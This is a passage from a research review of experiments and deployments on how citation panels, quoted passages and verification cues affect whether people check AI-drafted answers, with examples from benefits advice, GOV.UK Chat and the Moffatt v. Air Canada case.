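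Professional knowledge could also make the evidence more useful. An adviser who reads section 4.2 may remember that savings are defined in section 2, which a member of the public may not know to look for. But knowledge can be out of date, and a panel citing last year's policy would match the rule an adviser remembers from last year. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, though these ratings were not a test of expertise.

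Errors were also far more common in the experiments than most offices would tolerate. Theta was wrong half the time, and about 30% of the answers about the news articles were false. If an adviser's tool is wrong in one draft out of 20, checking usually confirms that the draft was fine, and the adviser may gradually stop checking. The participants worked for about 15 minutes, too short a time for this to happen.

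## Experiments on layout, level of detail and explanation length

Advisers may be more willing to keep checking drafts if each check is quick. Designers can speed up a check by moving the source closer to the sentence that cites it, linking a single phrase to the matching words in it, or quoting only the relevant lines. Most experiments on these choices have measured clicks, reading time or opinions, and few have counted the errors people caught.

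### Where the sources appear

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four layouts with 372 people. Each person used a chatbot to research a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. The chatbot searched the web and put citation numbers in its answers. Each source had a card with its title, website and a short excerpt, and the layouts differed in where the cards appeared.

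| Layout | Where the cards appear | Clicks to open a source | Seconds spent reading sources | Hovers over cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 69 | 5 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation number | 1.2 | 23 | 6 |
| Footer | Below the answer | 2.2 | 41 | 26 |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the sentence that cites them | 2.6 | 52 | 33 |

The figures are averages per person for the whole session. People with the collapsible list opened the most sources and read them for longest, but this doesn't show that the design made them more careful. They had to click to see anything about a source, while people with the other layouts could skim an excerpt without clicking. Hovers are hard to interpret too, because the cards in a footer or sidebar fill more of the screen and the pointer may cross them by accident.

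Reading was brief in every group. A typical session lasted 23 minutes, so even 69 seconds was only about 5% of it.

The layout also affected when people looked at the sources. After writing part of the essay, people with the sidebar turned to the sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. People with the hover card more often added a citation and went straight back to writing. An adviser editing a draft might therefore check the sources more often with a sidebar, but the sidebar would also interrupt the work more.

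None of the layouts had a statistically significant effect on trust in the chatbot. From this, He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safety zone" in which they can add friction without losing users' trust. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. People also rated the sidebar as less useful than the collapsible list when the chatbot gave few citations.

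The essays showed a similar pattern. A language model, GPT-5.1, graded them on skills such as combining sources and weighing evidence. According to the statistical model, the sidebar group's overall score starts 0.36 below that of the collapsible list group and gains 0.02 on it with each citation the chatbot shows. The two groups are level when:

**0.02 × number of citations = 0.36, so number of citations = 18**

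Both published figures are rounded, so the true crossover could be between about 14 and 24 citations. The chatbot showed about 26 in an average conversation, or five or six per answer, which is above that range. The same calculation for rated usefulness (1.41 ÷ 0.04) gives a crossover of about 35 citations. The model therefore predicts that, in an average conversation, people with the sidebar would write slightly better essays but find the tool slightly less useful.

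This result only weakly supports using a sidebar in a benefits office. He and Liu assigned the layouts at random but not the number of citations, which depended on what people asked. They also required everyone to cite at least four sources, so nobody could ignore the cards completely. Most importantly, they didn't plant wrong answers, and a high essay score doesn't show that someone would have noticed one. If the result carries over, a hardship fund draft with one or two citations falls in the range where the sidebar did worse.

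### Linking a phrase to its source

Even with a card beside the sentence, readers have to find the relevant words themselves. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) removed most of that search. They displayed an AI-generated summary of a doctor's notes next to the notes, and when readers hovered over a phrase in the summary, the interface highlighted the matching words in the notes. In one example, the summary stated that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked line described the condition as stable.

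Twenty people completed the study. Each answered four questions about summaries that contained real errors by GPT-4, two with the links and two without. The questions were deliberately tricky, requiring people to notice that the summary and the notes disagreed and work out which to believe. They answered 5 of 40 questions correctly without links (12.5%) and 28 of 40 with them (70%). When doctors had checked the summaries beforehand, people answered 75% correctly without links and 90% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People also answered significantly faster with the links.

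*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* describes SymGen, a similar system for text about data. In that 2023 study, 60 people compared summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics and decided whether each summary contained an error. The researchers had planted errors by replacing a number with a similar one from elsewhere in the table. In half of the summaries, people could hover over a number to see which cell it came from. With these links, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they found errors no more often and were no more accurate.

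The difference probably comes from what people were trying to do. The SymGen participants were told to look for errors and rewarded for each correct answer, so they had reason to check the numbers even without links. The people reading medical notes, who were more like busy advisers, were trying to answer a question, and without links many may have simply believed the summary. If so, links save time for people who would check anyway and help the others find errors they would have missed.

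However, the medical questions pointed people to the part of the summary that was wrong. An adviser who receives a five-sentence draft doesn't know which sentence to doubt, so the gain would probably be smaller than the increase from 12.5% to 70%.

The links can also be wrong. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' system, a language model split each summary into claims and matched them to the notes. Doctors reviewed 159 of these links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Some of the wrong links led to only one of two relevant sentences. In a policy, such a link could show the savings limit without its exception. The doctors typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary of about 150 words and its links, so an office could not check every draft this way.

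### Warnings about omissions and mismatches

A link from the draft can't reveal a condition that the draft leaves out, because there is no phrase to attach the link to. PaperTrail, the claim-matching tool for researchers, addresses this by listing relevant claims from the source papers that the AI's answer omitted. It shows omitted claims on red cards and included claims on teal ones. In the hardship fund example, a red card could show the adviser that section 4.5 excludes students.

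To test PaperTrail, Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI drafts of about 300 words each. The drafts discussed four papers on Mars missions that the participants didn't know well. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler panel that showed the source passage for a sentence when they clicked it.

| | Quoted passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
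| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. The reliance score compares the draft with the edited version word by word, ignoring minor words, and a score of 1 means the person changed nothing. People therefore trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. With quoted passages, people who trusted the AI more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06).

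The study had several problems that could have hidden a change in behaviour. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, but the system took about 90 seconds on average to answer a question. Someone who typed four questions could spend six of those minutes waiting, though a bank of ready-made questions gave instant answers. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered, and one could read only a line or two at a time on a laptop.

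The sample was also small, with only 26 people, and reliance scores varied so much between them that the study could easily have missed a change of 0.1. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded another 12 people who finished the study, for reasons such as rushing, typing gibberish or giving up on the slow responses. The people who remained were probably more patient than average.

A faster model might remove the delay, but the time pressure makes the study more relevant to a benefits office. A bigger problem is that the reliance score doesn't measure overreliance. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct leaves it alone, just like someone who never checked it, and someone who rewrites a sentence for style may leave its error in place. The study shows that detailed warnings can make people more sceptical, but not whether the warnings help them catch more mistakes.

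A simpler warning had the opposite effect on trust. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed stories about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted from a collection of 162 documents. One version of the tool compared each quotation with the stored text and underlined it in green for a close match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opened the document at that place. The other version showed quotations as plain text with numbered citations.

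Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 with the coloured underlines, on the same questionnaire that Martin-Boyle and colleagues used. The results may differ because of what each tool revealed. About 94% of the quotations matched closely, so people mostly saw green, while PaperTrail drew attention to what the AI had left out. A panel can raise or lower trust depending on what it reports, so designers can't judge whether it is working from a change in trust alone.

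The warnings were also much more reliable than those of the support checker used in the Google health audit. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations with a yellow or red underline and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up. This check was easier because the software compared wording and didn't have to judge meaning. A green underline therefore shows only that the words appear in the document. An exact quotation from last year's policy would be green, and so would one that leaves out the exception that follows it.

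People hovered over each yellow or red underline more often than over each green one, so the colours directed attention to the doubtful quotations. They also made more short visits to the source documents, an average of 1.3 compared with 0.35. However, the study didn't record how many false quotations they kept in their stories.

### How much of the passage to quote

The three-paragraph excerpts in the experiment with news articles may have been too short for some questions. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system that shortens excerpts much further. It looks for a passage so short that removing any sentence would change the model's answer.

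The software divides the document into blocks and discards those that the model doesn't need to reach the same answer. It then does the same with sentences, retesting the model as it goes. On a set of scientific papers, the best versions kept just over 3% of the text, or a little over 200 words per paper. Finding the passage cost slightly more than answering the original question.

Eight people tried BLIP on questions about four documents, including a police report and a legal document. They compared its passages with ordinary retrieved text, which was limited to 5% of the document or 500 tokens (about 375 words), whichever was shorter. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the ordinary ones 3.1. They felt BLIP gave the right amount of text 82% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary retrieval. Without a passage, they typically ran about two keyword searches and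 skimmed 18 matches to find the evidence.

These ratings show that people like short, relevant passages, but the study didn't test whether they could catch wrong answers. BLIP's method can remove the evidence needed to catch them, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the model fails to use section 4.5, which excludes students, and drafts a reply telling a student to apply. Deleting section 4.5 doesn't change the draft, so BLIP would delete it. The adviser would see a short, convincing passage without the sentence that exposes the error.

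Lin and colleagues accept that a misleading passage can pass their test as easily as a good one, and that only a person can tell the two apart. BLIP is more useful for identifying which text was enough to produce an answer. That would help the person maintaining the tool work out why it gave bad advice.

A minimal passage can be too short for a human reader even when the answer is right. One consisted of the heading "Use of force details" and a line naming the reporting officer, so participants couldn't tell whether he had used force or only written the report. In another case, BLIP kept a mention of Amazon that the model needed but readers didn't, because they could work out the company from the number of employees.

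A passage is long enough when the omitted text wouldn't change a careful reader's conclusion. That length depends on how the document is written, and none of this evidence gives a safe minimum in words. In the adviser's policy, a 12-word sentence might be enough for the application deadline, but the savings limit needs a definition from section 2 and any exceptions. As a practical compromise, BLIP's participants suggested highlighting the key sentences within a longer passage and letting people expand or shorten it.

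### Longer explanations

A longer quotation shows more of the policy, which may include an exception that the draft missed, whereas a longer generated explanation adds more of the model's own words. A model that has misread the policy can generate a long justification for its mistake as easily as a short one.

Kim and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none, and Irons and colleagues compared explanations with quoted passages, so neither experiment can show whether a long explanation is more persuasive than a short one.

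Longer explanations could help or hinder checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues point to earlier research on an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do and don't check the evidence. A detailed explanation could encourage this illusion, but it also contains more claims that might contradict each other, as some of the wrong explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Detail can also give people something to check against the source. If the explanation is only "the client meets the savings rule", the adviser has nothing to compare with the policy. Adding "because £9,000 is below the £12,000 limit" gives the adviser a figure they can see is wrong.

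To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to write the same claims in, say, 30 words and 120 words, and attach both versions to right and wrong answers. If people accepted more wrong answers with the longer version, the extra length would be persuading them. He and Liu cite research showing that users often prefer concise explanations to exhaustive ones, but preferences are a poor substitute for this test because a concise explanation can still be wrong.

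### Revealing details in steps

Interfaces can avoid a crowded screen by showing a brief signal first and the details on request. PaperTrail opens with a bar that shows how much of the relevant source material the answer covers, then lets people select a claim and read the evidence for it. With the coloured underlines, people likewise see the colour first and click if they want the document.

People may never get past the first step. He and Liu's participants with the collapsible list opened a source only four or five times in conversations with about 26 citations. A brief signal therefore has to be useful by itself. A red underline on a doubtful quotation is more useful than a button labelled "Sources" because it shows the adviser where to look. Neither PaperTrail nor the underline study compared showing details in steps with showing everything at once, so they don't show whether steps help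 people catch more errors.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest varying the detail with the difficulty of the question. A draft about the office's opening hours might come with a single link, while a draft about eligibility would show every condition with the relevant information from the client's record. The software would have to identify which questions are difficult, and if it classified a difficult question as easy, it would hide the conditions when the adviser most needs them.

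### Asking for a judgement first

Designers can also make it harder to accept a draft without thinking. For example, before showing the draft, the tool could ask advisers whether they think the client qualifies. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions, and the best-known paper on them is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). He and Liu cite it among work showing that friction can reduce overreliance but makes a task feel like more effort. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that forcing people to engage with explanations can make them less satisfied.

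Asking advisers for a judgement first adds time to every draft, including the correct ones. Suppose a tool writes 100 drafts, five of them wrong, and advisers currently accept three of the wrong ones. If asking for a judgement first takes an extra minute per draft and halves the number of wrong drafts accepted, advisers spend 100 extra minutes to prevent 1.5 wrong replies, or about 67 minutes for each one. That is worthwhile if a wrong reply wastes five hours of the client's and the council's time, but not if the adviser can correct it in 30 minutes.

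The tool could ask only when the stakes are high. If 20 of the 100 drafts concern eligibility and these include four of the five errors, the questions take 20 minutes. At the same rates as before, they prevent 1.2 wrong replies, or one for about every 17 minutes spent on questions.

A judgement-first design also depends on the adviser having a judgement to give. Someone who consults the tool because they don't know the rule can only guess, and may be glad to replace the guess with the AI's answer. A less demanding option would be to show the passage from section 4.2 first, so that the adviser reads the rule before the model's draft. This still takes time, and an impatient adviser could scroll past the passage.

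### Policy names, dates and versions

None of these experiments tested whether a policy name, an update date or a notice about a newer version helps people reject wrong suggestions. He and Liu gave the source's title and website in all four layouts. In the study with coloured underlines, both versions of the tool let people hover over a citation number to see the organisation, document type and year.

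That second study does suggest how the fields may compete for attention. With plain quotations, the 26 participants hovered over citation numbers about 90 times in total. With coloured underlines, they hovered over citation numbers only 30 times, but over the underlines 525 times. The colours may have drawn them away from the organisation and year. If the same happened in a council's tool, an adviser could see that a quotation was an exact match and never notice that it came from an old policy. To avoid this, the council could combine Xu, Zhao and colleagues' underlines with a date that is always visible, or with a warning colour for text it has since replaced.

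A proper test would need far more decisions than most of these studies collected. Suppose advisers accept 70% of drafts based on an outdated policy, and a "replaced on 1 March" notice reduces this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 350 decisions on such drafts with the notice and another 350 without it. If each adviser judged ten such drafts, each group would need at least 35 advisers, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The advisers would also have to judge many correct drafts, including some based on old policies still in force, to show whether the notice makes them reject good advice.

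## How people use sources in deployed systems

Records of ordinary web searches show that people usually read an AI answer and move on without clicking on a source. Experiments differ from everyday use at home or at work because participants know that someone is studying their answers and have little else to do for those few minutes.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary.

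| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows. People clicked a source in the summary in about 1% of visits, compared with 26% of cases in the experiment with Theta, where participants were answering test questions.

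The app recorded web addresses but not what was on the screen, so the researchers repeated every search between 7 and 17 April to find out which pages had summaries. By then, Google may have written a different summary with different links. The researchers also collected at most three sources from each summary, so a click on a fourth would usually have counted as going to another site. Both problems could make the 1% too low. But a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted towards the summary, which could make it too high. Even if the true rate were five times as high, people would have clicked no source on 95% of visits.

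The difference between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click, while someone who types a full question may only want a fact. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google dismissed the study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Google has a commercial interest in disputing the study, but an unusual mix of searches would be a real problem for this comparison. It would matter less for the 1% figure, because the true rate would have to be many times higher for clicking to be common.

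People can check an answer without clicking its sources, so a low click rate doesn't prove that they aren't checking. If the panel quotes section 4.2 in full, the adviser can compare it with the draft right there. People can also search again, as most of those who checked did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Some of the 65% in Pew's data may have been doing this. Other people already know enough to judge the answer.

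People can click on a source without checking the suggestion against it. A client might open the council's page to find the application form and never look at the savings limit. An adviser might open the policy, see the right title and go back to the draft without reading further.

Suppose a council replaces the links in its tool with quoted passages, and the share of drafts where advisers open the policy falls from 12% to 3%. Advisers may be checking drafts against the quoted passages instead, or they may have stopped checking because the neat quotations reassure them. The click log would be the same either way. To find out which happened, the council would have to sample drafts, identify the wrong ones and see whether advisers sent them.

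### What people say they would do

Far more people say they would click than Pew's records suggest. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British industry body, commissioned Ipsos, a polling company, to survey a nationally representative UK sample for its Artificial Intelligence Publisher Impact Study. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search.

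The Brussels Times gives a figure of 41% for search results without AI, but it attributes the 34% to Google's AI search mode rather than AI Overviews. Reeves is probably right to attribute it to AI Overviews, because he also reports that they make people 18% less inclined to click. A fall from 41% to 34% is about 17%, and rounding could explain the difference.

These percentages are shares of people, while Pew's are shares of page visits. Someone who says they would click might do so for one answer in 20. A fairer comparison is how much the summary reduces clicking. In Pew's records, people clicked on any link in 15% of visits without a summary and 9% of visits with one, a fall of 40%. This is more than double the 18% fall in the survey. The countries and searches differed, but people may also describe themselves as more careful than they are.

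The survey's findings on trust are more relevant to policy names. The Brussels Times reports that 90% of people believe a chatbot's answer if they recognise the source as trustworthy. This falls to 25% for a source they neither trust nor distrust and 10% for one they consider untrustworthy. About 35% said they would read no further if they highly trusted the source, and 32% said the same if they strongly distrusted it.

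If people behave this way at work, source names won't help a council's advisers decide which drafts to check, because nearly all of the tool's sources are official and advisers will trust almost every name in the panel. It is sensible to trust the council's policy, but a draft that cites the policy doesn't deserve the same trust, since audits have found many citations that don't support the answer. The 90% isn't a measure of overreliance, because the press accounts don't show how many respondents would have believed a wrong answer with a trusted name beside it.

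Publishers also have a stake in these results because they lose visitors when people stop at the AI's answer. In the same study, visits referred to premium UK publishers' sites fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. Reeves calls the research "our study" and argues that AI companies are using publishers' reputations to make their answers convincing. The publishers' stake may have influenced which questions were included in the survey and which results the AOP publicised, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

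About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves takes this as a sign that familiarity makes people complacent, but that goes further than his evidence. Daily users could equally be the people who are satisfied with the answers and so have less reason to leave.

### Watching people check

Observers can learn things about checking that clicks and surveys don't show. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers use AI tools for their own work. Each spent 30 minutes on a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one, while thinking aloud on a video call. The observers told participants that the study was about how they looked for information, and only mentioned checking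 afterwards. Most participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Participants often checked because something looked odd. One thought a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors. Another noticed that the tool had merged two items in a list. Two looked for evidence when a claim seemed bold. Noticing these signals depends on knowing the subject or the source, so a newcomer may miss them. One participant admitted to accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible, though others said they were more careful with subjects they didn't know. In the benefits office, an experienced adviser would find it odd if a draft gave the savings limit as £12,000, but a trainee wouldn't.

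Six participants also pointed out an inaccuracy but accepted the answer anyway. One saw that the tool had written "GPT-4" where the paper had "GPT-4v" and decided the difference didn't matter. The same person did check where a paper's data came from, because the purpose of the task was to understand the dataset. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people skip a check when a mistake would matter little to them.

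Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information, for instance in a thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment "may never come". Postponing is reasonable for someone who will spend months on a thesis and rewrite it several times, but an adviser who postpones the check until after sending the reply has in effect decided not to check.

People can become careless after a successful check. One participant, who had seen ChatGPT misquote sources before, looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The quotation wasn't strictly accurate, because the tool had joined two sentences, but the participant decided that it was correct and didn't check the next two quotations. One good result is weak evidence. If a tool gets a quarter of its quotations wrong, the first one someone checks still has a 75% chance of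 being right.

People most often checked a claim by opening the source and looking for it there, which was often slow. The tools rarely showed where in the document the claim appeared, so people used the search function, which failed when the tool had reworded the source. One person searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and located the passage only after deleting "theory". An adviser could have the same trouble if the draft mentions a "savings limit" and the policy calls it a "capital threshold". A link to the exact clause would solve this.

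Some checks failed because the sources were bad. Participants found links to missing or obsolete pages, and one asked for sources three times and received invented references. Titles also misled people, since a paper could sound relevant but not support the claim. An academic search tool wrongly labelled one paper as a systematic review, and a participant who didn't want systematic reviews believed the label and discarded the paper. Labels in an evidence panel carry the same risk, since an adviser may ignore a binding policy if the software marks it as a consultation draft.

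The study can't show how often people check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they couldn't observe most quick decisions not to check, because people don't mention what they haven't thought about. The researchers also chose tasks where checking was possible, and participants worked in front of an observer. Both would tend to make checking look more common than it is.

### Tools in public services

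Some organisations have tested tools much like the one in the hardship fund example, although the person who checks the answer varies.

| | Caddy | Nava's chatbot | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Citizens Advice advisers | Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles County | Members of the public |
| What the tool shows with its answer | Links | Quoted passages and links | Links to GOV.UK pages |
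| Who checks | A supervisor, before the adviser sees the answer | The caseworker | The person who asked |

Before Citizens Advice introduced the AI tool Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case asked a supervisor by chat and waited for an answer. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the supervisor now sees Caddy's draft with a box for edits and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer with any context the supervisor has added.

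Citizens Advice ran a four-to-six-week pilot in six local offices. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and response times fell from ten minutes to four. The 80% is an acceptance rate, although Stanford Law School treats it as the share of answers that were correct. Measuring how many errors supervisors let through would require comparing the approved drafts with the policies.

The team also compared advisers who had Caddy with a control group, in what DSIT's project summary, *Caddy*, calls a randomised controlled trial. The summary reports that advisers with the tool were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports instead that advisers were 1.5 times more likely to *say* they could resolve the issue. This is a much weaker finding, because an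 adviser who confidently told a client to apply to the wrong fund would count as a success on both confidence and self-reported resolution.

Supervisors are well placed to catch errors because they know the rules better than trainees do, but waiting for them causes delays. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice has been exploring this for experienced staff. It also hopes to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that people could use without review. Such a bank would need effective dates even more than the live tool does. A supervisor could correctly approve an answer stating the £10,000 savings limit in March 2027, but the stored answer would become wrong on 1 April and nobody would be assigned to recheck it.

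Macleod and Austin argue in *Seeing the System* that human review isn't enough unless the reviewer can see the sources and their dates, understands the system's limits and has the power to reject an answer, and the tool records what the reviewer saw and did. Without these conditions, reviewers may take the blame for errors they had no practical way to catch. Austin is affiliated with the Citizens Advice group that developed Caddy, so the argument draws on experience of the tool, but it doesn't measure how well Caddy's supervisors check answers.

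**Nava's chatbot.** Nava Labs, part of the US company Nava PBC, built its chatbot for staff who help families apply for benefits. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* describes a plain-language answer followed by a panel of quoted passages, each linked to the original document. The model gives only document and paragraph numbers, and the software copies the text. This resembles the stricter design suggested earlier for SpheriCity.

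In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients. They estimate that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with larger gains on harder questions. If this is a relative increase, a caseworker who would get half the questions right alone would get about 70% right with the chatbot. The trial measured the effect of seeing the AI's answers, so it is good evidence for giving caseworkers the tool, but it doesn't show how much the quoted passages contributed.

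A separate 14-week pilot included 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. Someone who asks one question a week gets little practice at judging the answers and may not see a bad one for months.

The heaviest users worked at sites with active training, regular encouragement from managers and support from colleagues. If those caseworkers also gave better advice, the training could be the reason. The pilot's evidence on workload was inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* nevertheless reports that the tool reduced learning costs, a more definite claim than Chen and colleagues make in their own summary.

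Caseworkers interviewed for Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) trusted the chatbot more than a general Google search because every answer showed its source. In an interview reported in Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*, one caseworker was pleased not to have to leave the chatbot to search for answers. That caseworker may have read the quoted passages and had no need to search, or may have accepted the answer without checking it.

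Caseworkers also feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a visible "last updated" date on every answer. Nava PBC lists this fear among the things that slowed or stopped use of the chatbot. This is rare direct evidence about update dates. It shows that some staff want them enough to avoid a tool without them, but not that the dates would help staff catch outdated answers. Showing the date each rule took effect would address their fear more directly.

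Members of the public who use GOV.UK Chat have no supervisor to check the answer and often know less about the rules than an adviser. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Users appreciated the features that made it easy to check answers at the source, and one of three messages shown to new users encourages them to do so. The team analysed 4,764 user journeys but didn't publish how many people followed a link to check an answer, so the published findings don't show whether users actually check.

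Checking matters because some answers are incomplete. The Government Digital Service puts the chatbot's accuracy at 90% and says inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question. A link can help, but only if the reader reads beyond what the chatbot has already covered. Someone who asks about childcare and gets a correct but partial answer may open the page, find the sentence they have just read and leave without seeing the rest of the answer.

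The satisfaction figures from the app pilot are less reliable than they appear because the survey had only 45 responses. Of the respondents, 73% (about 33 people) found the chatbot useful and 64% (about 29) were satisfied with it.

### Separating the panel from the rest of the tool

Organisations introduce evidence panels as part of a whole system, so the panels' effect is hard to isolate. Caddy's control group worked without Caddy, so any difference could come from the draft, the links or the quicker reply. Supervisors also reviewed every answer, and they may have caught bad drafts from memory more than by checking links. No supervisor reviewed the Nava chatbot's answers before users saw them, but every answer included quotations, so there was no comparison group without them. There is also no published comparison of answers with and without links from the GOV.UK Chat pilots.

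Comparing advisers who open the sources with those who don't wouldn't solve the problem because, as with Theta's links, the two groups may differ in other ways.

These deployments can show how people behave when checking is only a small part of their job. A 15-minute experiment could not have shown that caseworkers forget a tool exists because they run benefit checks only once or twice a month, or that supervisors become a bottleneck. If a third of staff never open the tool, even a perfect panel won't help them. When supervisors are overloaded, a panel that takes five minutes to read may be worse than a shorter one.

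An organisation could test whether one part of the panel affects checking by varying that part at random. For example, Citizens Advice could show supervisors the effective date on a random half of the drafts, then compare how many wrong drafts they approved with and without it. The main difficulty is that the test would need many drafts. If the tool is wrong in one draft out of ten, getting the earlier estimate of about 350 wrong drafts per group would take 3,500 drafts per group, or 7,000 altogether. The early results for Caddy came from just over 1,000 calls. Someone would also have to review all 7,000 drafts to find the wrong ones.

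A national service could manage this, but a single council might need years. The council could instead test advisers on invented cases during training, where it can plant as many errors as it likes without harming a client. This would have some of the weaknesses of a laboratory experiment, since advisers would know they were being tested, but it would still involve real advisers working with their own policies.

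### When the linked page contradicts the answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer acted on a chatbot's answer without knowing that the source contradicted it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares (reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family). The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date.

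The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to an Air Canada page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the policy didn't apply to requests made after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also provided the link.

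Air Canada argued before British Columbia's small claims tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this because Air Canada hadn't explained why the web page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and the other wasn't, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

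The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision has limited legal weight outside this dispute because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada provided little evidence, leaving out even the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The reasoning also rested on the relationship between a company and its customer, and a court might expect more of a benefits adviser, whose job includes knowing the rules, than of a grieving passenger. But an organisation that gives the public an AI tool would be unwise to assume that it can avoid liability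 for a wrong answer by linking to the correct page.

The link was also a poor way to expose the error. It was attached to the name of the fare, so it looked like further reading rather than evidence for the 90-day rule. The decision doesn't record whether Moffatt opened it. Anyone who opened it would still have had to find the sentence about completed travel and realise it contradicted the chatbot. If the reply had quoted that sentence directly below the 90-day claim, Moffatt could have seen the conflict before buying a ticket.
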